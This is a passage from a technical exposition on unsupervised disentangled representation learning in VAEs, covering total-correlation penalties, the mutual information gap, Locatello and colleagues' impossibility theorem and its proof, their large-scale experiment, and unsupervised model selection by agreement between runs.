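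FactorVAE trains an additional network, a discriminator, to tell real lists of latent values from shuffled ones, in which each coordinate comes from a different picture. If the coordinates are independent, shuffling doesn't change their distribution, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Kim and Mnih found that the discriminator's estimate of the total correlation was consistently too low, although the true value fell during training. β-TCVAE instead estimates the total correlation by applying a weighting formula to each small batch of pictures, which is also biased but needs no additional network. Both papers reported more disentanglement than a β-VAE for a given quality of reconstruction or fit to the data.

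But independence does not guarantee useful coordinates. Kim and Mnih note that if the encoder ignores the picture and always outputs the prior, total correlation is zero but z contains no information about the picture. Rotation is also a problem, as it is in factor analysis. If the coordinates match the normal prior exactly over the whole data set, total correlation is zero however they are rotated, so it cannot identify the axes that correspond to position and size.

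Real factors may also depend on one another, like the thickness and width of the metal blocks. Chen and colleagues tested this case with computer-generated faces that varied only in pose. They made some combinations of the two head angles up to four times as likely as others. Some β-TCVAE runs separated the angles even when the angles were correlated, but good runs became less frequent overall.

### The mutual information gap

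Chen and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no classifier. It uses the mutual information I(zⱼ; vₖ) between a coordinate zⱼ and a known factor vₖ, which is the number of bits by which knowing zⱼ reduces the uncertainty about vₖ. The most it can be is H(vₖ), the *entropy* of the factor, or the uncertainty that exists before anyone looks at the coordinate. For each factor, one finds the coordinate with the most information and the runner-up, subtracts, and divides by the entropy. The *mutual information gap*, or MIG, is the average over all K factors:

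MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_runner-up; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

Three equally likely shapes have an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If the best coordinate holds 1.2 bits about the shape and the runner-up holds 0.3, the score for shape is (1.2 − 0.3) / 1.58 = 0.57. (Chen and colleagues' own evaluation on dSprites left shape out and scored only size, orientation and position.)

Subtracting the second-highest value makes the score sensitive to rotation. If a representation stores x + y and x − y instead of x and y, both coordinates are equally informative about x, so the gap is zero. The score also drops when a model stores the same factor twice.

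This rule can score the β-VAE's treatment of orientation too low. A sine and a cosine together describe an angle perfectly, but each holds the same amount of information about it, so the gap for orientation is close to zero. The formula can also be too lenient, because it considers one factor at a time. A coordinate that stored 6 × (horizontal position) + (size), with sizes numbered from 0 to 5, would hold both factors completely. If no other coordinate held any information about them, both would get the full score of 1, although a person reading that coordinate would have to divide by 6 and take the remainder to find the size.

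### Reasons to expect meaningful axes

Proponents had arguments as well as favourable pictures to support their expectation of meaningful coordinates. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) compared the conditions for disentangling to those in the brain's visual pathway. In both, the learner sees continuously varying factors at many closely spaced values and is under pressure to remove redundancy. Separate coordinates also allow factors to be recombined. One of Higgins and colleagues' models drew an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination absent from the training data. They acknowledged that nothing guaranteed that the coordinates would align with factors people find intuitive, but found such alignment very common in practice.

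The trouble with orientation suggests that "one coordinate per factor" is the wrong definition. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) replaced it with one based on symmetries, which are transformations such as moving an object or changing its size. The set of all these transformations forms a *group*, G, because doing one after another gives a further transformation in the set and each can be undone. Suppose G is a product of subgroups G₁ × … × Gₙ, for example one for position, one for size and one for orientation. A representation f is disentangled if it meets two conditions:

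- Each transformation t of the world has a counterpart in the representation, so that transforming the scene and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it first: f(t · w) = t · f(w) for every state of the world w.
- The representation divides into n parts, and transformations from Gᵢ change only part i.

*Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) explains that the definition does not set the number of dimensions in a part or the axes within it, so a single part can represent orientation with both a sine and a cosine.

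The definition is more exact than the old one, but someone still has to choose the subgroups. Shifts in the plane are the product of horizontal and vertical shifts, but they are equally the product of shifts along the two diagonals, and with respect to the diagonals the pair x + y and x − y is disentangled. The usual factors are the right ones only if an analyst has picked the matching decomposition. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that a learner cannot discover the transformations from still pictures alone and must interact with its environment.

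### Face-selective neurons in macaques

The best evidence that the axes of a β-VAE are more than an accident of training comes from neuroscience. Unlike a set of pictures, recordings from single neurons have axes of their own, because each neuron is a physical unit. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) used existing recordings of 159 neurons from two macaques that had looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. The neurons are in a brain region that responds much more to faces than to other objects.

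The researchers trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of the faces, using 40 values of β and ten random seeds for each. They kept the 51 most disentangled models, as judged by a measure that needs no labels. Then they predicted each neuron's firing rate from a model's coordinates, using a regression that uses as few coordinates as possible. A neuron's *alignment* is high if a single coordinate has nearly all the weight in this prediction.

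The β-VAEs aligned with the neurons about as well as random subsets of the neurons aligned with the full set (p = 0.43 for the difference). They scored higher than all eight alternatives, including an ordinary VAE, principal components, a large face-recognition network, and a face model for which people had marked 80 points on every photograph. Across all 400 β-VAEs, the correlation between disentanglement and alignment was 0.96. The relationship also held among models with the same β, so β alone does not explain it.

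The researchers also used the match in reverse, to reconstruct faces from neural activity. For 62 faces that the models had not seen in training, they estimated each coordinate from the activity of one neuron and passed the estimates to the decoder. A β-VAE could reconstruct the faces from 12 neurons, whereas the ordinary VAE needed 27 to produce pictures that 300 human judges rated about equally good.

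Two details of the design weaken the comparison. The researchers selected the β-VAEs for disentanglement but the ordinary VAEs for how well they fitted the data, so part of the difference may come from the selection. They also replaced the neurons with random mixtures of them to test whether the neurons' own axes matter, and alignment dropped sharply. But the mixtures used only positive weights, so two of them would correlate at about 0.64 even if the original neurons were uncorrelated. The test therefore made the neurons more alike as well as changing the axes, and a pure rotation would have been cleaner.

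The coordinates also cover only part of what the neurons respond to. For about 10% of the neurons, one β-VAE coordinate explained more than half as much variance as all 50 coordinates of the hand-marked face model together. Higgins and colleagues attribute the small number of coordinates to the small set of faces, since β-VAEs usually train on nearly a million pictures. In 2024, *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing* reported that the coordinates of a similar model did not seem to capture fine details, such as the relative position and size of the eyes, that earlier work had found encoded in the macaque face regions.

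Some of the coordinates were also hard to name. When 300 people chose among 17 labels for each of the 11 coordinates of one model, an average of 32% chose the most popular label, compared with 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71%, so some coordinates had a fairly clear meaning and others had none that people could agree on. The study is good evidence that β-VAEs and macaque neurons divide up faces in partly similar ways, but weaker evidence that a person would recognize those divisions.

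### How the noise chooses the axes

None of this explains how a β-VAE settles on particular axes, since its prior is the same in every direction. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the choice to the encoder's *diagonal* posterior. The encoder outputs a variance for each coordinate but no correlations, so the noise in one coordinate is independent of the noise in the others. Rolínek and colleagues assume that the designers chose this form to simplify calculation. They proved its role in selecting the axes, which they acknowledge earlier work had suspected.

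A linear decoder might turn two latent coordinates a and b into three pixels, 4a + b, −3a + b and 5a − b. Noise in a with variance σₐ² then adds an average squared error of (16 + 9 + 25)σₐ² = 50σₐ², and noise in b with variance σ_b² adds 3σ_b². When the variances are small, the KL term depends on them almost entirely through their product. If that product is fixed at 0.0001, the total error is smallest, at 0.245, when σₐ² = 0.00245 and σ_b² = 0.0408, so a is encoded more precisely than b.

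If the latent axes are turned by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the turn, every picture comes out as before when there is no noise. But both coordinates now matter about equally, so the error from the noise is 30.5 times one variance plus 22.5 times the other, and no division of the noise brings it below 0.524. The VAE objective therefore favours the original axes over the turned ones. The error is lowest, at 0.232, when the axes are about 5 degrees from the original ones. At that angle, the pixel changes caused by one coordinate are at right angles to those caused by the other. These are the directions of principal components analysis, the method that Tom Swift applied to his metal blocks.

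Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version of this for curved decoders. If each coordinate is either precise or pure noise, the noise causes the least error when small changes in different coordinates change the pixels in perpendicular directions. This condition is realistic, since on dSprites the simplified formula that depends on it stayed within 3% of the true KL term for more than 90% of training. They also trained a β-VAE whose encoder could output correlated noise, which removes the advantage of any particular angle.

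| Model trained on dSprites | Disentanglement, from 0 to 1 | Departure from right angles |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE with independent noise | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |

The disentanglement score is a variant of the mutual information gap. An untrained decoder with random weights has a departure of 1.86, so the models without independent noise did little better than chance. The noise clearly matters, but a score of 0.33 is still low. Right angles in pixel space differ from the factors of a scene, and principal components did not give Swift a separate component for width either.

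Requiring right angles also doesn't determine the directions when two factors affect the pixels equally. Moving a shape one step sideways changes about as much as moving it one step up, so the diagonal directions x + y and x − y satisfy the condition as well as x and y do. Higgins and colleagues' model still found the horizontal and vertical axes, perhaps because the positions in dSprites fill a square. In a square, x and y are independent, but x + y and x − y are not, because a shape with the largest possible x + y has to be in one corner, which fixes x − y. Independent coordinates must therefore follow the sides of the square. This reason for preferring x and y would disappear if the positions were spread evenly over a disc.

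## The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues

When the positions of a shape fill a square, requiring the factors to be independent favours x and y over x + y and x − y. This requirement can also determine the rotation in factor analysis if the factors are not normal, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. Both cases involve only linear changes of the factors, but a neural network also allows nonlinear ones. Locatello and colleagues proved that some nonlinear changes mix all the factors and still produce independent coordinates with exactly the original distribution.

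### The statement

Theorem 1 concerns a list of d factors, z = (z₁, …, z_d), with d at least 2. The factors are independent and have a probability density, so p(z) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ), but the distribution of each factor can have any shape. Under these conditions there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible factor values onto itself, with two properties:

- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j at almost every point u. A small change in any one factor therefore changes every coordinate of f(z).
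- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u. The new coordinates have the same joint distribution as the factors, so they are independent too.

"Almost every" allows exceptions with probability zero, such as single points. Because f is one-to-one, anyone who knows f can compute z from f(z). Locatello and colleagues call z and f(z) "completely entangled".

### The proof

The proof constructs f in five steps. Φ(a) denotes the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a.

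1. Replace each factor value by its cumulative probability, gᵢ(zᵢ) = P(factor i ≤ zᵢ). A size that exceeds 84% of all sizes becomes 0.84. Each factor is now uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each coordinate, a step the proof calls h. The value 0.84 becomes 0.99, because a standard normal variable is below 0.99 about 84% of the time. The coordinates are now independent standard normals.
3. Multiply the list by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. (The rotations of factor analysis are orthogonal matrices.)
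4. Apply Φ to each coordinate, which makes the coordinates uniform again.
5. Apply g⁻¹, which gives each coordinate the distribution of the original factor.

In one line, f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(z)))).

Step 3 is the only one that mixes coordinates, and it works because of a special property of normal variables. The joint density of two independent standard normals n₁ and n₂ is

(1/√(2π)) e^(−n₁²/2) × (1/√(2π)) e^(−n₂²/2) = (1/2π) e^(−(n₁² + n₂²)/2)

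This density depends only on n₁² + n₂², the squared distance from the origin. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the plane without changing any distance or area, so the density after the multiplication has the same formula in the new coordinates. It still splits into a product of one term per coordinate, so the new coordinates are independent. The argument is the same for d coordinates. Tilting a uniform distribution on a square makes its coordinates dependent, so the proof first converts the factors to normal variables.

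The other four steps change each coordinate separately, with nonzero slopes. By the chain rule, ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ is the matrix entry Aᵢⱼ multiplied by some of these slopes, so it is nonzero whenever Aᵢⱼ is.

Locatello and colleagues show that there are infinitely many suitable matrices by using A = I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and v is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. They choose α between 0 and ½, set the first entry of v to √α, and make the other entries equal. Every α gives a different matrix. For pictures with four factors (horizontal position, vertical position, size and hue), α = ¼ makes every entry of v equal to ½. The matrix then has ½ on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else, so each new coordinate in step 3 is half of one factor's normal value minus half of each of the other three.

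### A worked example with two factors

Suppose a picture has only two factors, horizontal position z₁ and size z₂, both uniform between 0 and 1. Steps 1 and 5 then change nothing. With A = (1/√2)[[1, 1], [1, −1]], the first new coordinate is the sum of the two normal values divided by √2, and the second is their difference divided by √2.

| Position, size | Normal values | After multiplying by A | New coordinates |
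|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.84, 0.50 | 0.99, 0 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| 0.50, 0.84 | 0, 0.99 | 0.70, −0.70 | 0.76, 0.24 |
| 0.84, 0.84 | 0.99, 0.99 | 1.41, 0 | 0.92, 0.50 |

The point (0.50, 0.50) stays where it is. Moving the shape to the right, from 0.50 to 0.84, raises both new coordinates from 0.50 to 0.76. Enlarging it instead raises the first to 0.76 and lowers the second to 0.24. Conversely, raising only the first new coordinate, from 0.50 to 0.92, both moves the shape to the right and enlarges it, as the first and last rows of the table show.

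### Two sets of factors behind the same pictures

Two hypothetical programs draw pictures. The first picks a position and a size uniformly at random and passes them to a drawing routine g. The second picks two uniform random numbers, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, calculates a position and a size from them as f⁻¹(ẑ), and passes these to g. The second program's factors are ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, and its decoder is g(f⁻¹(ẑ)).

Since f⁻¹ also preserves the distribution, the positions and sizes in the second program are independent and uniform, as in the first. Each picture therefore has the same probability under both programs. The same holds if the drawing routine adds random noise.

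Suppose a method examines the pictures and returns position and size. This representation is disentangled for the first program but completely entangled for the second, where turning the dial ẑ₁ changes both position and size. Because both programs produce the same pictures, the method cannot adapt its answer to the program and must be wrong about at least one of them.

More pictures do not help, because unlabelled pictures determine only their own probability distribution. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) contrast this with learning from labelled examples, where a simple method such as copying the labels of the nearest known examples approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow.

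### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, meaning any combination of independent factors and a decoder, so it doesn't imply that a method must fail on a particular collection of pictures. For example, a method that always returns position and size is right whenever those are the factors. Locatello and colleagues say that disentanglement may be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. In their commentary, they add that some models may naturally converge on the true factors rather than on f(z).

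The theorem also does not apply to learners that receive more than separate pictures. A learner can distinguish between the two programs by using labels, the order of frames in a video, or the results of moving an object.

Locatello and colleagues proved their theorem only for independent factors, but they expected a similar result for dependent ones. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) state in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that no fixed prior on the latent variables is enough for identifiability when the observations are independent draws from one distribution, whether or not the prior treats the variables as independent.

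The requirement of a density matters even less. The positions in dSprites form a grid of 32 columns and 32 rows. A grid has no density, but it allows an even simpler construction. With the columns and rows numbered from 0 to 31, the first new coordinate is the column number, and the second is the row number plus the column number, minus 32 if the sum exceeds 31. All 1,024 pairs still occur equally often, so the new coordinates are independent, but moving a shape one column to the right changes both.

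An analyst can still read out the coordinates of a trained β-VAE. The theorem implies only that the images alone are not enough to determine whether those coordinates are the factors that generated the images.

### Why the bias has to suit the data

Locatello and colleagues conclude that inductive biases are necessary "both for the models" and "for the data sets". The bias in the model makes a method choose one of the many solutions that fit. The method also needs an assumption about the data, because the solution it chooses may not be the true one. In the example with two programs, a rule that prefers position and size settles the choice, but it gives the same answer for pictures from the second program, where that answer is wrong.

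*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) gives an example in which the same rule selects different factors depending on the data. The position of a ball on a field can be given either as x and y or as a distance from the centre and an angle. Suppose a method must choose between these two descriptions and selects the one whose factors are independent. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, x and y are independent, so the method will return them. On a round field it will return the distance and the angle, because those are independent on a disc and x and y are not. That result is wrong if the program that drew the pictures picked x and y and discarded all points outside the circle.

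### The 1999 result on nonlinear mixtures

Researchers on independent component analysis had met the same problem two decades earlier. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions unless the functions that mix the hidden variables are restricted. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes the solution as "highly non-unique" for data without structure in time. He adds that the full account, published in 1999, also proposed an identifiable version that strongly restricts the nonlinearity.

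One way to obtain such solutions is the *Darmois construction*, which Gresele and colleagues set out. Suppose two people are talking in a room and two microphones record them. At any moment the microphones give two readings, x₁ and x₂, and both readings depend on both voices. Define

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁)

y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

Here X₁ and X₂ are the two microphones' readings at a random moment. The variable y₁ is the first microphone's reading, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The variable y₂ is the rank of the second microphone's reading among all moments when the first microphone had the same reading, also scaled from 0 to 1. Whatever the first microphone's reading is, y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent of y₁. But y₁ is only a rescaled recording that still contains both voices. Starting with the second microphone gives a different independent pair, which also fails to separate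 the speakers.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not surprise readers who know this literature. They consider its main novelty to be the explicit construction of two sets of latent variables that are completely entangled with each other. The Darmois construction, which starts from the measurements, guarantees independent components, but not, in general, that every component depends on every hidden variable. Theorem 1 starts from the factors and guarantees this dependence almost everywhere. Locatello and colleagues point out that the result is intuitive for normal factors, where f is a rotation, but also holds for uniform ones. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello's thesis, credits his co-author Olivier Bachem with the first sketch of the result.

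The theorem is thus a modest addition to the mathematics, and it matters mostly because of the methods it applies to. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty for dependence between latent coordinates, but the coordinates are independent in both z and f(z), so the penalty is zero for both. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* mentions that work on nonlinear independent component analysis had recently shifted to observations that depend on time or come in groups.

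### The objection that the mixed factors are contrived

The second program seems needlessly complicated, because it converts its numbers to normal values, mixes them and converts them back before doing everything the first one does. One might therefore expect any method that prefers simple decoders to find position and size. This objection is consistent with the theorem, because a preference for simple decoders is an inductive bias. But the theorem could be irrelevant in practice if such a preference is common in learning methods and reliably selects the true factors.

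The objection partly holds in the example with uniform factors. Near the centre of the square, f is almost a rotation, and a small change in one new coordinate changes position and size each by about 0.71 times that amount. At the point (0.999, 0.50), the multiplier for the first new coordinate is 7.7. A method that penalizes steep slopes could detect this distortion and favour the original factors.

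The latent variables of an ordinary VAE, however, have a normal prior, and then mixing them need not make the decoder more complex. Suppose the decoder's first layer multiplies the latent variables n by a table of weights W. If the latent variables are An instead, a decoder whose first layer has the weights WAᵀ gives the same output, just as rotated loadings fit rotated factors in factor analysis. The two decoders have the same number of layers and weights. They also have the same sum of squared weights, which is the quantity that penalties for large weights most often use. By these measures, the entangled decoder is exactly as simple as the disentangled one. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights could distinguish them, but it would favour whichever version had more weights near zero.

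Rolínek and colleagues showed that training a VAE can still favour certain axes because the encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate. Simon and colleagues tested this with a β-VAE whose encoder could produce noise of a much more flexible shape, keeping the rest of the architecture and the training procedure the same. Over ten random seeds, the average mutual information gap, a measure of disentanglement, fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on 3DShapes, a set of pictures of coloured objects in a room. Four other measures also fell on both sets. The flexible model could learn a simple decoder just as well, so simplicity alone was not enough to recover the factors.

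Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, tested autoencoders on more realistic pictures. They used an image generator to make eight collections of 3,000 pictures each. Each collection had two known factors, such as the pose and fur colour of a cat. They trained several ordinary autoencoders, including one with extra layers that favour compact codes. That model reconstructed the cat pictures well, but its coordinates had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the factors, even after they matched each coordinate to the factor that suited it best. Across the eight collections, the autoencoders did no better than principal components analysis. Horan and colleagues do not claim to have tried every setting, and a preference for compact codes differs from a preference for simple decoders. Still, their results make it hard to believe that standard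 training finds the factors by default.

Simon and colleagues found the same with normalizing flows, invertible networks that calculate an exact probability density for each data point. They trained 720 flows on artificial data with 3, 6 or 9 factors, and added a constraint on the decoder to half of the flows. All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but the unconstrained ones consistently failed to recover the factors.

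Gresele and colleagues tried to specify what is contrived about the mixed solution. Its decoder depends on the distribution of the factors, because the conversion to normal values and back uses that distribution. If the first program began to draw large shapes more often, its drawing routine could stay the same, but the mixed decoder would need a new f to keep its coordinates independent. It would be a strange coincidence if a mechanism in nature matched the distribution of its inputs so closely.

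It is difficult to turn this intuition into a usable test. Gresele and colleagues examined an existing criterion from research on cause and effect, which requires that

∫ log|J(c)| p(c) dc − ∫ log|J(c)| dc = 0

Here c is the list of hidden causes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, p(c) is their density, and |J(c)| is the factor by which the mechanism stretches a small volume around c. The difference is zero if the stretching is unrelated to how common each value of c is. But if the causes are uniform, p(c) is 1 everywhere, so the two integrals are equal for any mechanism. The Darmois construction always returns uniform variables, so it always passes, as does any mixture of them that the theorem's f produces.

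Other criteria do exclude f. If position and size changed the pixels by equal amounts and in perpendicular directions, the two new coordinates would change them in directions about 139 degrees apart at the point (0.84, 0.84). Horan and colleagues and Simon and colleagues prove that the factors can be identified under geometric assumptions of this kind, together with some condition on the factors' distribution or range. Horan and colleagues say that their result does not contradict the theorem, while Simon and colleagues write that theirs challenges "the prevailing impossibility claims".

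The first description is more accurate, because Theorem 1 applies to arbitrary decoders and a proof that excludes most decoders at the outset cannot refute it. Simon and colleagues have a better case against the broader slogan that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, which Locatello and colleagues had already qualified. The practical value of the new results depends on how often real factors meet their conditions. Simon and colleagues' result for dependent factors requires, among other conditions, that every combination of factor values can occur. The thickness and width of Armstrong's metal blocks would not meet this condition, since no block could be thicker than it was wide.

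## The experiment with 12,000 trained models

The impossibility theorem does not rule out methods whose inductive biases happen to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on pictures with known factors to find out whether the existing methods had such biases. The models received only the pictures, and the researchers used the factors afterwards to score the results.

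### Six methods under equal conditions

Four of the six methods were the β-VAE, its variant with a gradually relaxed capacity limit, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. The other two, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II, penalize covariances between latent coordinates. Each method has a setting for the strength of its penalty, such as β, and the researchers tried six values for each method. They ran every combination of method and value with 50 random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights) on each of seven image datasets. That makes 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 runs, and repeating the whole study would take one graphics processor of the time about two and a half years.

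The pictures came from dSprites, three harder versions of it, Cars3D, SmallNORB and 3DShapes. The harder versions had random colours, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. Every run used the same network architecture, ten latent coordinates and 300,000 training steps, so no method could score higher because it had a better network. Some methods therefore ran without their original settings. β-TCVAE, for example, trained on batches of 64 pictures instead of 2,048.

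Locatello and colleagues fixed the six strengths for each method before they saw any results. Trying more strengths after a disappointing score would have favoured whichever method they tuned most. It would also have used the labels, which someone who needs an unsupervised method does not have. They acknowledge that a method might have done better with a strength outside its six.

### How much depends on the seed

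No method was consistently the best, and their score ranges overlapped heavily. The researchers tried to predict each run's disentanglement score from its method alone, which amounts to guessing the average score for that method. This explained 37% of the variance in scores, averaged over the data sets and six measures of disentanglement. Predicting from the method and the strength together explained 59%. Runs with the same method and strength differ only in their seed, so the seed accounts for the other 41%. In many cases a run with a poor strength and a lucky seed beat a run with a good strength and an unlucky one.

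The results behind these averages varied widely between datasets. Method and strength together explained 83% of the variance on SmallNORB, averaged over the six measures, but only 32% on dSprites with noisy backgrounds. The shares also depend on the design, since a wider range of strengths would probably have made the strength look more important and the seed less so. Scoring errors are unlikely to account for much of the 41%, because *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* reports that the models ranked similarly when the scores were computed twice, with 10,000 pictures each time.

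### Choosing a run without labels

A high score from one run in 50 is of little use if you can't tell which run it was, so Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to choose. They found no general rule for the best strength, so they tested whether settings that work on one data set also work on another. In each trial, they took the runs with one random seed and picked the setting with the highest score. They then ran that setting with a new seed and compared the result to a randomly chosen run. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 trials in which the chosen setting won or tied. The second column comes from *A Sober Look*, which added an eighth data set and a seventh measure and brought the total to more than 14,000 models.

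| Where the chosen setting had to prove itself | Seven data sets | Eight data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set, same measure | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same data set, different measure | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different data set, same measure | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different data set, different measure | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Choosing at random would win about half the time. Only the first row is much better, and it requires labels for the data set that the user wants to understand. The third or fourth row applies to a user who has labels for another data set. Even with the ideal setting, this user would have 50 runs of varying quality and no way to rank them.

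Ranking single runs requires a score that can be computed without labels. The researchers tried the reconstruction error, the KL term, the whole VAE objective and the total correlation. Some of these correlated with disentanglement on some data sets, but the researchers found no consistent pattern. The theorem had given reason to expect this difficulty.

### Selection by agreement between runs

A user without labels can still compare the runs with one another. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) developed a method for doing this, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. They assume that disentangled representations of the same data are alike, while entangled ones differ from one another. They base the first part of this assumption on Rolínek and colleagues' finding that the noise in a VAE favours particular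 axes. If training finds those axes, different seeds should give the same coordinates except for order and sign; otherwise, each run should give a different mixture.

UDR compares each run with others that have the same settings but different seeds. For every pair of runs, it measures how similar each coordinate of one is to each coordinate of the other, ignoring signs. It then squares each coordinate's strongest similarity and divides by the sum of that coordinate's similarities to all coordinates of the other run. It averages the results, leaving out coordinates that do not change with the picture. The run's score is the median over its comparisons.

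Suppose x and y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and one run stores them as x and y while another stores them in the opposite order. With correlation as the measure of similarity, each coordinate has a correlation of 1 with one coordinate in the other run and 0 with the other, so the score is 1² ÷ (1 + 0) = 1. If the second run stores x + y and x − y instead, all four correlations are 0.71 in size, and the score is 0.71² ÷ (0.71 + 0.71), or about 0.35.

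Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, 3,600 of them from Locatello and colleagues' experiment. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings by four measures that use labels, or 0.60 when UDR also compared runs with different settings. The correlation among those four measures was not much higher, at 0.67. In one test, increasing the number of comparisons per run from five to 45 raised UDR's correlation only from 0.51 to 0.61.

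This improves on choosing at random, but Duan and colleagues list several limits. UDR cannot find a single good run among many bad ones, because no other run resembles it. It also doesn't penalize models for leaving out factors, and such models often score higher than those that learn all of them.

Agreement also shows only that the method and the data repeatedly lead to the same answer. For the ball on the round field, the model could learn distance and angle with every seed, even if the program had picked x and y. Duan and colleagues accept this, arguing that a data set can have several equally valid sets of factors (colour as hue and saturation, or as red, green and blue) and that a model should get credit for finding any of them. Their score therefore suits a user who wants some stable description better than one who wants the factors that a particular process used. In 2022, *Evaluating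 Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* proposed another way to select models and still described the problem as open.

### Independent samples with correlated means

Most of the six methods penalize dependence between the coordinates of the encoder's random draws. But people who use a trained model usually take the encoder's mean as the representation. Locatello and colleagues computed the total correlation for both. As the penalty got stronger, the total correlation generally fell for the random draws but rose for the means. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because it penalizes correlations between the means directly.

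Noise can produce this difference. For two normally distributed coordinates with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). If the means of two coordinates each have a variance of 0.1 and correlate at 0.9, their total correlation is 1.2 bits. If the encoder then adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each, the covariance stays at 0.09 but the variances rise to 1, so the draws correlate at only 0.09 and their total correlation is 0.006 bits. The penalty is then almost zero, although the means, which the user reads, still correlate at 0.9.

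The researchers estimated total correlation by fitting a normal distribution to 10,000 representations. A high value is a reliable sign that the coordinates depend on one another, but a low value is only weak evidence of independence because the estimate can miss nonlinear dependence. Most of these methods did not produce independent coordinates in the usual representation, and independence would not have been enough to recover the factors anyway.

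### Disagreement among the measures

All the measures of disentanglement except Modularity ranked the models similarly on dSprites and its versions with colours and *The Scream*, but their rankings were only mildly similar on the other data sets. *A Sober Look* gives an example of two models trained on 3DShapes whose latent traversals look about equally good. The first has a higher mutual information gap than the second (0.66 against 0.33) but a lower score on DCI Disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94), a measure based on how much each coordinate helps to predict each factor.

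The mutual information gap penalizes spreading one factor over several coordinates, whereas DCI Disentanglement penalizes mixing several factors in one coordinate. A perfect representation has neither fault, and the two faults often occurred together in the trained models, so the two metrics' rankings of the models are correlated. But for someone who wants to know what a coordinate means, a coordinate that mixes factors is a bigger problem than a factor spread over two coordinates.

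The result also depends on how the measure estimates the link between coordinates and factors. *A Sober Look* applied the same scoring rule to links estimated in three ways (decision trees, mutual information and a linear classifier) and often got different rankings. It recommends the DCI rule with trees or mutual information, and ideally with both.

### Learning later tasks from fewer examples

Advocates of disentanglement had argued that separate factors would let a later program learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to predict the factors from each model's representation. They defined efficiency as the accuracy after 100 examples divided by the accuracy after 10,000, so a classifier that reached 40% and then 80% would score 0.5. Classifiers trained on more disentangled representations were not reliably more efficient, although decision-tree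 classifiers on 3DShapes did seem to benefit, according to two of the measures.

The ratio is a crude statistic. Some models had a high efficiency on the *Scream* pictures only because their accuracy was poor with any number of examples. Disentanglement did correlate with accuracy itself on the dSprites versions, but the researchers could not tell whether separating the factors caused this, since some measures of disentanglement may also give higher scores to representations that contain more information. They also advised caution about the negative result because the models had mostly failed to become disentangled, so the experiment provided little evidence about how useful a well-disentangled model would be.

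Two of them, Locatello and Bachem, then worked with van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber on a harder task. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019) used puzzles similar to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common type of intelligence test. The program is given a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing and has to choose it from six candidates. In every row, one to three factors stay constant. For example, the objects in a row might all be the same colour. The wrong candidates resemble the right one but break the pattern.

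A disentangled representation suits this task because a constant factor gives a constant coordinate. If x stays at 6 while y takes the values 1, 2 and 3, a program that receives x and y can detect the constant factor from the first number alone. A program that receives x + y and x − y gets 7, 8, 9 and 5, 4, 3, and first has to learn that the two numbers always add up to 12.

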